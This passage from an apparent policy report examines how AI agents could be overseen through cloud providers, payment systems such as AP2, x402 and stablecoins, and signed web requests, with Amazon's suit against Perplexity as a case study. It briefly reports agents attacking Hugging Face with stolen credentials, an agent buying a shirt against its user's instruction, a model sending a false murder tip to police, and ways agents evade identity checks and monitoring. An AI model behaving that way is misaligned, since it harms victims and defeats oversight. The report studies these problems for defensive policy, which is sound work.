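Reporting thresholds spare small customers, but they also give large ones a reason to divide their work among providers. If reporting began at 1,000 chips, a customer could rent 400 from each of five companies, and none of them would have to report it. The November rule partly addresses this by adding together data centres that are networked to work as one, but that does not help when the providers are unrelated. Dividing the work seriously hampers the training of a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but agents can work separately on five clouds almost as easily as on one.

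Requiring every provider to check every customer would close that gap, but it would cost small providers more per customer. A firm with 300 customers can't spread the cost of identity software, audits and legal advice over millions of accounts, as a large provider can. Restricting the checks to foreign customers, as the 2024 proposal did, saves less than it seems to, because a provider has to ask all its customers for some evidence to find out which are foreign.

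Foreign providers are a harder problem. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that customers may move to countries with weaker oversight, so the scheme depends on several countries adopting it. American control over advanced chips gives the US government some influence abroad, and under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face consequences. But an agent that calls a hosted model needs only an ordinary server with no advanced chips, and companies in almost any country can supply one.

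Some rules rely on foreign companies to check their own customers. A 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. Much like a model provider searching its own logs for an authority, the buyer does the checking itself, so the government has to trust the results or find an independent way to test them.

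When a reseller rents computers in bulk from a cloud provider and sublets them to its own customers, the provider's records show only the reseller's account. An investigator then has to ask the reseller who was using a certain machine at a certain time. For this reason, the 2024 proposal would have extended identity checks to foreign resellers. Each reseller still adds another set of records that may be incomplete, and possibly another country whose courts have to approve a request.

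Stolen accounts defeat identity checks more directly, because the identity on file is genuine and belongs to someone else. In July the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from an environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Better checks on that customer would have revealed nothing about OpenAI. Ordinary criminals do the same. ITPro's *Alibaba ECS instances targeted in new cryptojacking campaign* describes attackers who took over machines on Alibaba's cloud to mine cryptocurrency. The service could automatically add computing resources as demand grew, so the attackers could expand their mining, and a customer might not notice until the bill for it arrived.

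In that campaign the attackers disabled the machines' security software, and in one case removed it before it could raise an alarm. The firewall that exposed ROME was a service of the cloud provider, so an agent that controlled only its own server could not uninstall it. Monitoring from outside the rented machine is therefore safer from tampering, though it reveals less about what the machine is doing. It also works the same way whether the account belongs to a criminal or a victim. A provider could combine it with a check for sudden changes, such as a small business that normally rents two servers starting fifty overnight.

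None of this helps when the operator owns the hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that AI companies with their own data centres should not escape the rules by classifying their computing as internal. These companies would in effect have to keep records on themselves. An outside auditor would then be more important than usual, because the company would have both the records and a reason to interpret them in its own favour.

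Cloud providers have no record of an agent that runs on a few machines in an operator's office, so their customer identity checks can't identify the operator. ROME's developers released the model openly, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without a cloud account or an API key. Such an operator still depends on an internet connection and on the websites where the agent acts. Agents might also obtain computers for themselves, as some have in tests.

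### Watching a few clouds and watching society

A few cloud companies host the systems of hospitals, newspapers, political parties and government departments. If the law makes those companies look for suspicious agents, they will have to monitor their other customers too. A government could use the same powers to learn which organisations a newspaper's servers had contacted, or to cut off a campaign group by calling its software an unsafe agent. The danger grows with the market share of the largest providers, which also makes them attractive for oversight.

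Heim and colleagues reply that cloud providers could do much of the proposed work without reading customers' files or messages, using limited data that they mostly have already, such as billing records and hardware use. They add that a high threshold would confine the scheme to customers whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which excludes almost every hospital, newspaper and individual.

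These replies are fairly convincing for large training runs, because a record that a company used 20,000 chips for three months reveals little about any individual. They are much weaker for agents. ROME's developers learned of the problem from network traffic, which is more revealing than a count of chip-hours. For example, a list of the addresses that a law firm's server contacts may identify its clients. A threshold high enough to protect the public's privacy would also miss nearly every agent. The pottery agent and a fraudulent copy of it both fall far below any level Egan and Heim had in mind.

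Lowering the threshold would produce many false accusations. Suppose a cloud provider has a million customers, of whom 100 run fraudulent agents, and an automated check catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 10,100 customers, and 99% of them would be innocent. Suspending those accounts automatically would interrupt thousands of legitimate businesses, and if people reviewed each case first, they would spend most of their time examining the affairs of innocent customers.

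Confidential computing may eventually reduce the conflict for some kinds of check. Heim and colleagues suggest that it could let customers prove particular facts about their work, such as which data they used to train a model, without revealing the rest, but this needs further research. They also warn that a scheme under American control could make foreign governments and other public bodies reluctant to use American clouds. If those customers left, the scheme would no longer cover them.

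It would be less intrusive for the provider to monitor a customer's traffic for the customer's benefit and send the alerts to the customer, much as happened with ROME. Companies that run agents have good reason to want this, and it requires no report to the government. For operators who would ignore an alert, the provider could keep basic connection records for a limited time and search them only after a specific complaint, starting from one network address and one time. An investigator could then find the account behind a fraudulent page without the provider examining a million other accounts, as long as the complaint arrived before the records expired.

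## Payments: what card networks and stablecoins record about agents

An operator who owns the hardware can avoid a cloud provider's identity checks, but still needs a way to collect payments from visitors to make money from a fraudulent page. Agents doing legitimate work also need payment services to buy things like domain names and data. But payment companies can observe only activity that involves money. The agents that broke into Hugging Face relied on stolen credentials rather than purchases, so there were no payments for a bank to notice.

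### Three banks behind most spam-advertised goods

The best evidence that payments can be a bottleneck comes from email spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam-advertised goods from the email to the delivered product. From August to October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam. They picked out the sites that sold medicines, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software and traced them to 45 affiliate programs. An affiliate program runs the shop, supplies the goods, takes the payments and pays spammers a commission on each sale.

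To find out who handled the money, the researchers attempted 120 orders, each with a different prepaid Visa card, and obtained the transaction records from the card issuer. Of these orders, 76 were authorised. The records listed only 13 acquiring banks, which receive card payments on merchants' behalf. Three of them handled payments for over 95% of the goods when the researchers weighted the programs by how much spam advertised them.

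That figure measures advertising rather than sales. It also depends on the assumption that every site in a program used the same bank, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions.

A concentrated service makes a good oversight point only if it is also hard to replace. A single registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but a spammer could get a new domain elsewhere for under a dollar. A new merchant account took days or weeks to open, and the researchers found no payment processor that would open one in less than five days. They therefore proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain online payments to the acquiring banks identified in the study. With a modest number of undercover purchases, investigators could update the list of acquiring banks faster than sellers could open new accounts.

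### What happened when the banks acted

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules, and owners of well-known brands began complaining to the card networks about individual merchant accounts. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured the effect using data on 429 successful orders from 40 programs over two years, and on about 170 complaints. Accounts that drew a complaint nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what the programs did after an account stopped working.

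| Outcome | 48 accounts with a complaint | 185 accounts without one |
|---|---|---|
| Program used another account at the same bank | 5 (10%) | 67 (36%) |
| Program moved to a different bank | 33 (69%) | 84 (45%) |
| No later order succeeded | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |

Most complaints led a program to switch banks rather than close. Banks that accept high-risk merchants commonly hold back 10% of a merchant's revenue for three to six months. A program that lost its account was likely to forfeit that money, which in many cases exceeded $1 million.

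Sellers of counterfeit software did worse. One software manufacturer pursued all the programs and each new account they opened. Within weeks, a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that every such program had closed, though two had kept their accounts by dropping that manufacturer's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other companies' software.

Every card transaction carries a code for the type of business, and the online pharmacies adapted by making these codes less accurate. In 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy transactions had the right code, but in the last two months of the study nearly 70% had a wrong one, such as cosmetics or groceries. Some pharmacies also demanded identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, which drove away real customers as well.

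Attempts to take payment in other ways, including Bitcoin, failed. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found something similar in the leaked database of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After the service lost access to PayPal, customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

The comparison with AI agents is weakest on this point. The spammers depended on payments from members of the public, who found cryptocurrency unfamiliar or inconvenient, but an agent that buys data from another program can pay in cryptocurrency as easily as by card. The precedent still applies to an operator who uses agents to defraud people, since the victims have to be able to pay.

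### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

When an agent orders something by card, the merchant and the bank usually cannot tell whether the cardholder approved the purchase. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide evidence of that approval. In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

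AP2 relies on signed permissions called mandates. *Agents of Commerce* explains that the original version had three, for the user's intent, the contents of the cart and the payment. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay. Each can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular basket.

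Suppose the pottery teacher asks an agent to order 50 kilograms of clay for a beginners' class, for at most $80, and then leaves to teach.

1. The agent drafts open mandates containing these limits. A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software rather than a language model, shows them to the teacher, who signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
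2. The agent chooses a supplier, which sends back a signed checkout listing the clay and the price, $74.
3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. A hash of the supplier's checkout ties both of them to this basket.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, such as the teacher's bank or digital wallet. The provider checks the purchase against the signed limits and releases a payment credential. The card network may check it too.
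5. The supplier checks the checkout mandates against its own basket and the teacher's limits, and asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor confirms that the credential covers this checkout.
6. The supplier issues a receipt for the checkout, and the processor issues a signed receipt for the payment.

The process is simpler if the teacher stays at the screen, because the teacher sees the finished basket and signs the closed mandates directly. But approving every purchase takes time. CryptoSlate estimates that each manual confirmation costs 3 to 10 cents for someone whose time is worth $25 an hour. That is trivial for a $74 order, but it exceeds the value of many payments between programs.

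The specification treats any agent as a potential attacker, so it requires every check to run in ordinary program code, even if a company uses a language model to communicate with the agent. It also forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. Because the agent is responsible for following this rule, a careful credential provider would keep its own list of used mandates.

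If the teacher disputes the charge, an investigator has to combine the checkout mandate and receipt, which the supplier or the agent may be able to provide, with the payment mandate and receipt, which may be available from the bank, the network or the processor. The investigator recomputes the hash of the checkout, confirms that both mandates refer to it, checks the signatures and matches each receipt to its mandate.

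The investigator can then establish what limits the teacher signed and what the supplier offered, and confirm that the payment was for that basket and that each company accepted its part. This is much better evidence than separate entries in three companies' logs. But the payment mandate identifies the basket by its hash, so the bank may need the supplier's copy to find out what the agent bought. AP2 sets no rules for how long anyone must keep these records or how an investigator can obtain them.

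### Who pays for the wrong clay

The clay that arrives is stoneware, which needs to be fired at about 1,200°C. The teacher's kiln reaches only 1,100°C, and the teacher had mentioned this to the agent some weeks earlier. All the signatures are valid, the price is within the limit, and the supplier has delivered what its checkout listed.

The supplier can argue that it filled the order correctly. The teacher can argue that the agent's developer is at fault, because the agent knew about the kiln and left the firing temperature out of the mandate. The developer can reply that the teacher read the limits and signed them. All three arguments are consistent with the record. Deciding who loses the $74 requires a rule about who bears the risk of an incomplete mandate, and AP2 leaves dispute resolution to others.

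The missing evidence is also outside the payment record. The teacher and the agent discussed the kiln, so the only copy of that conversation held by anyone else may be at the model provider, which may have deleted it by the time the clay arrives.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on research with the data company Artemis, also describes uncertainty over whether the user, the company that runs the agent, the model's developer or the merchant is responsible for a wrong purchase. Existing law was not written for purchases delegated to agents. The rules for card disputes also assume one clear order, whereas agents may make thousands of payments an hour to other agents that make payments of their own.

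Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using account access that the user granted weeks earlier and that still works. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

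AP2 should prevent the shirt purchase if the retailer requires a mandate, because the user didn't sign one. It is much less useful for the clay, because the agent stayed within limits that were wrong.

### Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes

Two card network schemes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, give an agent a token, a substitute for the card number that the network can link to that agent and restrict. The network can then recognise the agent's purchases and cancel its token without cancelling the cardholder's card. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also lets an agent identify itself to a merchant by signing its web requests.

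These schemes cover only agents that use them. If a user gives an agent an ordinary card number and the agent types it into a checkout page, the purchase looks to the bank like the user's own.

PYMNTS's *Cards Make Their Case in an Agentic World* (2026) describes Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Capital One as competing to handle agents' payments. In October 2026 Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). But Hobart-Williams reported the same month, in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026), that agents still made few of Visa's transactions.

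### Paying with stablecoins through x402

A card works well for a $74 order, but the fixed part of the card fee can exceed the price of a two-cent database query. For very small payments, developers have turned to stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value in an ordinary currency, usually one US dollar. Stablecoin transactions are recorded on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read.

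x402 is the most widely used protocol for agents to pay this way. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed it with Cloudflare, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers set aside in 1997 and that went largely unused. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, explains how a payment works:

1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a weather forecast.
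2. The website replies with code 402 and a price.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats the request.
4. A company known as a facilitator checks the authorisation, records the transfer on the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

The agent then gets its forecast without needing an account with the website, an API key or human approval, as FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) points out.

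A public blockchain records each stablecoin payment's paying address, receiving address, amount and time. It contains no names, and an address is a string of characters that anyone can create for free. For a card payment, the issuing bank knows the customer's name, but the public cannot see the transaction.

It also contains nothing that distinguishes an agent from a simple script. Public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but Hodge notes that most participants do not make these claims and nobody verifies them.

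This weakens oversight by model providers as well as by banks. According to FintecDaily's summary of a report by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, model access was the largest category of purchase through x402 on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. If a provider sells model access this way without opening an account for the buyer, searching its logs for a canary can still turn up the right conversation, but it will lead to a blockchain address rather than a customer.

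### How much agents are paying

Estimates of x402 payments vary widely because researchers exclude different things. The table compares figures from Visa, Hodge and Chainalysis.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | Payments left after removing identified fake trades and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Chainalysis, in FintecDaily | To September 2026 | All payments | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |
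| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | All payments found on three blockchains | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Hodge | Same | Likely commerce | Not given | $25.6 million |
| Hodge | Same | Likely commerce by agents | Not given | About $0.15 million to $1.9 million |

Hodge first removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which together made up about half the money. Hodge then used two tests to estimate how much of the rest agents had spent. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, and it put agents' share at 7.5%. The stricter test also required the pattern to last for months and the payer to have either registered as an agent or paid more than one seller, which lowered the share to 0.6%.

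Both tests could miss an agent that always pays the same service the same price, because it would look like a script. Hodge works for TRM Labs, which sells blockchain monitoring and would benefit from the increased monitoring the article calls for. But the company would gain little by understating how much agents spend, which makes the low estimate more credible.

Fake activity accounts for much of the difference between the raw and adjusted totals. Some users pay themselves to make a service look popular, a practice called wash trading. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, reports that Artemis classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. In a separate article, Four Pillars puts the share at 20% to 30% after the early surge. Artemis keeps its detailed method secret to stop projects from evading it,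 so outsiders cannot check the figures.

Payment sizes vary widely. Visa's summary says the average payment is a fraction of a cent, but its own totals imply about 14 cents. Chainalysis found that 87% of payments on Base were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. Payments above $1 made up 95% of the value, according to TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026). A monitor that examined only those larger payments would cover nearly all the money but miss most of the payments.

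The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that about 4,000 wallets (software that holds the keys to one or more addresses) accounted for about 90% of adjusted x402 spending. Investigators could look into that many wallets one at a time. But an operator can replace a wallet in seconds, whereas a spammer who lost a bank account waited weeks for another.

### Exchanges, issuers and money-laundering rules

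Someone has to fund a new wallet, and most people get stablecoins from an exchange, a company that trades them for ordinary money. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, calls for exchanges to identify their customers and to send details of the payer and recipient with transfers to other exchanges. Countries may relax the second requirement for transfers below $1,000. These duties apply to businesses, not to people who send tokens directly from one private wallet to another.

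An investigator can trace an agent's payment back through the ledger to the transfer that funded the wallet. If that transfer came from an exchange, the exchange should know who the customer was. The trail may stop if the money came from another private wallet or if the agent earned it, as some agents have in tests.

The company that issues a stablecoin has more direct control. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in one stablecoin, USDC, and nearly every listed merchant asked for it. USDC's issuer, the American company Circle, can block an address so that the tokens there cannot be moved. In August 2022 it blocked addresses belonging to Tornado Cash, a service that obscured where tokens came from, after the US government sanctioned the service. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, subjects stablecoin issuers to anti-money-laundering rules and requires them to be able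 to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

Circle is therefore an even narrower bottleneck than the three banks that served the spammers. An operator could switch to another token, but few x402 merchants would accept it. Freezing works best against a large balance, however. It cannot recover the two cents an agent has just spent, and an operator who spreads $500 over a hundred wallets loses only $5 for each one frozen.

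Deciding which wallets to freeze is also hard. Hodge observes that agents' payments fall below nearly every limit on value but exceed nearly every limit on number. For example, an agent that makes 20,000 two-cent payments in a day spends $400. A rule that flags transfers over $1,000 would miss all of these payments, and a rule that flags more than 100 payments a day would flag almost every busy agent, honest or not.

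### Cutting off lawful users

Payment companies can also cut off people who have broken no law. In December 2010 PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, days after it began publishing leaked American diplomatic cables. No court had ordered them to, and in January 2011 the US Treasury declined to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list. DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected donations for WikiLeaks, sued Valitor, Visa's partner in Iceland. It won in the country's Supreme Court in April 2013, after WikiLeaks had gone more than two years without most card donations. Valitor had to restore the service or pay a fine for each day of delay.

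The campaign against spam raised a similar concern. Levchenko and colleagues acknowledged that some of the goods might be legal in the countries where the banks were located. If American banks had refused whole categories of payment to those banks, they would also have cut off any honest merchants in those categories. The complaint system also served brand owners better than the public. Several pharmacies responded to complaints by replacing brand-name drugs with generic versions, which may have resolved the trademark problem but did not make the medicines safer.

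Payment companies have a reasonable answer to part of this. An acquiring bank has to refund customers when a merchant disappears, so it cannot be expected to accept every merchant. The complaints that McCoy and colleagues studied were also fairly precise, because brand owners had to buy something from a site and show the card network which account took the money. These points justify closing an account on specific evidence, but they do not excuse cutting off WikiLeaks without a quick way to contest the decision. A company that cuts someone off should at least give a reason and offer a prompt appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

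A card network that suspects fraud can suspend one agent's card token without affecting the cardholder's other payments, so a mistake might only delay the pottery teacher's clay delivery. A stablecoin freeze is harsher because it locks all the USDC at the address, and an anonymous owner would probably have to give a name in order to object.

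## Websites: signed agent traffic and the Amazon and Perplexity dispute

A card network can recognise an agent that pays with its own token, but by then the agent has already visited a shop, read its pages and perhaps logged in to a customer's account. The shop often doesn't know that the visitor was an agent. Websites would be good places to oversee agents if they could identify them, because agents do much of their work there and a site can turn a visitor away immediately.

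### Why an agent looks like its user

A browser requests a page from a website and displays it. When an agent operates the browser, the site receives the same kind of request as when a person does. If the browser runs on the user's own computer, the request also comes from the user's usual network address and carries the user's login.

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to a federal appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The site exchanges data only with the user's browser.

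Web requests normally include a User-Agent line that names the software making the request. A programmer can write anything there, so a request labeled "Chrome" may come from an agent, and one labeled as a well-known search engine may come from an impostor. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that honest agents also have a reason to call themselves Chrome. Many of them use Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, and want sites to send pages that display properly. Network addresses are not much better evidence, because an agent on a rented server uses the cloud provider's address.

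Sites have long relied on CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software) and on checks for unusual behaviour. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) argues that these are not enough against agents used for fraud, whose activity looks human and stays within normal patterns. The paper supports this with examples rather than measurements. Large sites can sometimes detect agents, as Amazon had done with Comet's agent in its store by early August 2025. But Amazon employees spent many hours on tools to detect and block the agent, which a district court found cost well over $5,000. A small site, such as a pottery supplier's, could not do this for every new agent.

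At the end of 2025, only seven of the 30 prominent agents in the AI Agent Index had published stable details that sites could use to recognise them, and the proportion is probably lower among less prominent agents. This makes agents harder to recognise and their traffic hard to measure. A site can count the agents that identify themselves, but it will count an agent that passes for a person as a human visitor.

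### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for adding a digital signature to an agent's requests. The company behind the agent signs them with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to make one.

Suppose the pottery teacher's agent comes from a company with the website agent.example and wants to look at some clay on shop.example.

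1. The company publishes its public key in a file at a standard location on its website.
2. The agent's software prepares the request and chooses which parts to sign. These must include the shop's name and the address where the company publishes its key. The software also sets the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. It signs these details with the private key and adds the signature to the request.
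4. The shop reads the company's address in the request and downloads the key file, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The shop checks that the signature matches the signed parts and has not expired.
6. The shop decides what to do with the request under its own rules.

In simplified form, the request looks like this:

```
GET /clay/50kg
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: Chrome
Signature-Agent: agent.example
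Signature-Input: signed parts = method, host, path, Signature-Agent
                 created = 10:42:00, expires = 10:43:00, key = K7
Signature: 4f9a...c21e
```

The first line contains the method (GET, which requests a page) and the path. The User-Agent line can still list Chrome, because the last three fields identify the agent. If someone changed the path to another product's, the signature would no longer match.

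The check has three results: valid, invalid and unverified. A request is unverified if, for example, the shop cannot reach the company's website to get the key. Meunier and Major advise sites to keep this result separate from the other two, because otherwise a brief fault at agent.example could make all its agents look like impostors.

If a signature covers only the required parts of a request, anyone who obtains a copy of the request could reuse the signature on any page of the shop's site until it expires. The specification recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare recommends about one minute, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*.

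Signing the method and path limits a copied signature to one kind of request for one page. The signature still does not cover the body of the request, which holds the contents of a submitted form. A dishonest intermediary that handled the teacher's order could change 50 kilograms to 500 without invalidating the signature. To prevent this, the agent has to include a hash of the body and sign the hash too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, but a site that accepts orders from agents would be wise to require it.

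### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key matching a public key published at a particular address signed the listed parts of the request. The request may still be a copy of an earlier one. The signature does not establish who operates the agent, what the agent is for, whether it is harmless or whether the user approved the request.

If agent.example signs for 50,000 customers with one key, the shop cannot tell the teacher from the other 49,999, so it can only block all of them or none. Identifying the teacher would require agent.example's records, so a signature completes only the first step of attribution. That step is still valuable because it identifies one company to contact, whereas an authority using the canary protocol may have to ask several model providers to search their logs.

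One of Anthropic's models sent a false, anonymous murder tip to the Philadelphia police. If Anthropic had signed its test agents' requests and the police website had recorded the signatures, anyone who looked into the tip could have traced it to Anthropic. Signatures are most useful in cases like this, where the operator is careless rather than malicious.

A malicious operator can leave its requests unsigned. Sites cannot treat an unsigned request as suspicious, because most web requests are unsigned, including nearly all those that people make. They also cannot assume that a person sent it. Meunier and Major write that a site that finds no signature "has learned nothing about the sender". An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and publish a key at a new one. The protocol does not try to prevent this, since its purpose is to help honest operators who want sites to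 recognise their agents.

A stolen signing key causes the same problem as a stolen API key, because the signature is valid but identifies the wrong party. The company can remove the stolen key from its file, but a site that keeps a copy of the file for a day may accept the key for up to a day after its removal. The protocol has no faster way to cancel a key.

A site that wants to know an agent's purpose needs information from elsewhere. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a June IETF draft by authors at Cloudflare and Amazon, proposes a standard format in which agents can publish their identity, purpose and expected request rate. This is close to the "agent card" that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024. A site can check the request rate by counting requests, but it has to take the stated purpose largely on trust because the company running the agent fills in the card.

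Meunier and Major also advise against giving each person a separate key, because sites could use it to track that person. Identifiers that name a responsible person would therefore require something beyond Web Bot Auth.

### Who signs and checks requests

People at Cloudflare and Google wrote the specification, which the IETF, a body that develops many of the internet's technical standards, adopted as a working group draft on 1 September 2026. The current version expires on 5 March 2027. The working group is well behind schedule, having originally aimed to submit its main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026.

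Some companies already use signed requests, although the standard isn't finished. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Amazon's cloud division introduced signing that year for customers who run browser agents on its computers. Cloudflare checks signatures in the firewall it provides to websites, so a small shop can have them checked without writing software. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also relies on signed web requests.

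The same few companies write the specification, run agents and protect websites. This should speed up adoption, because a signature is worth adding only if sites check it. It also gives those companies considerable influence over which agents can access websites.

### Amazon's case against Comet

Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about agents before Comet's release. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity had previously agreed to keep its agents out of the Amazon store until the two companies reached terms. According to Search Engine Journal, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome and openly identify its agents.

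Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025).

According to Smith's opinion, the dispute centers on Perplexity's decision not to use a User-Agent line showing that the user had activated an agent. Such a line would have allowed Amazon to block the Assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the line after Amazon first blocked the Assistant, and the appeals court did not resolve this.

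Perplexity also argues that Amazon's motive is to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements, according to Atkins (2026) in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. The table sets out the main disagreements.

| Question | Amazon | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Must the agent identify itself? | Yes, so that the store can decide whether to admit it | No, because it acts for a customer who is already entitled to be there |
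| Is the customer's consent enough? | No, the store must also agree | Yes, the agent has the same permissions as its user |
| Who enters Amazon's computers? | Perplexity, because its servers direct the Assistant | The user, because only the user's browser contacts Amazon |
| Is Comet comparable to an ordinary browser? | No, because the Assistant acts by itself | Yes, much like a browser that fills in an address at checkout |

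Each side has a reasonable point about consent. Few shops would object if a customer asked a friend to order something. But when the same software acts for thousands of customers, a shop has to deal with the consequences if, for example, it repeatedly orders the wrong item. If the software identified itself, the shop could notice such a pattern and contact the developer, but it could also use that information to exclude a competitor.

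### What the courts decided

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals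 suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

Chesney relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a website that combined users' contacts from several social networks. It caused messages to be sent through Facebook for its users and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held it liable. Perplexity preferred a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension recorded data that Facebook had already sent to users. A district court found that the extension did not access Facebook's computers in the sense the law required.

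On 4 August, a three-judge panel set aside the injunction. It found neither precedent a close match, because the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed access without discussing it, and the Assistant does more than record what a user sees. The panel concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant as a tool. To show that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, it quoted EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

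The panel also noted that the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve its ambiguities in favour of the accused. If Perplexity had broken the law, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the panel doubted that Congress intended this.

Much of this reasoning depends on where the browser runs. A company that logged in to Amazon through browsers on its own servers would contact Amazon's computers directly, so it would have a weaker defence. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to run agents on users' own computers, where they are hardest for sites to recognise.

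In the Amazon and Perplexity dispute, the panel considered a temporary order under two statutes and limited its holding to the facts before it. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and whether evidence of greater control over the Assistant would change the result. It also said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. Nothing in the ruling requires a site to admit an agent that it can recognise and block. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in saying that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

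Amazon asked the court to reconsider. MLex (2026) quotes its argument that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned, to guard against" agents' rogue actions. Amazon is in effect claiming to be a gatekeeper. It has some qualifications, since it can see what happens in its store and act within seconds, but it also sells advertising and has launched its own agents, so it profits from keeping some agents out. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

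### The move to contract law

Later that month, Amazon acted against a second agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the company began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted.

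Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment methods and that it keeps them in secure storage. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages and show customers products without regard to their history. An outside expert could test the complaint about login details, which concerns security. The complaint about personalised pages is mostly about Amazon's control over what shoppers see, and it would apply even to an agent that identified itself perfectly.

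On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing the company of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter because the panel had limited its decision to the existing record. Constantin says both of Amazon's moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. A customer's consent may make an agent's visit lawful under the hacking statutes, but the same customer may have promised Amazon not to use an agent.

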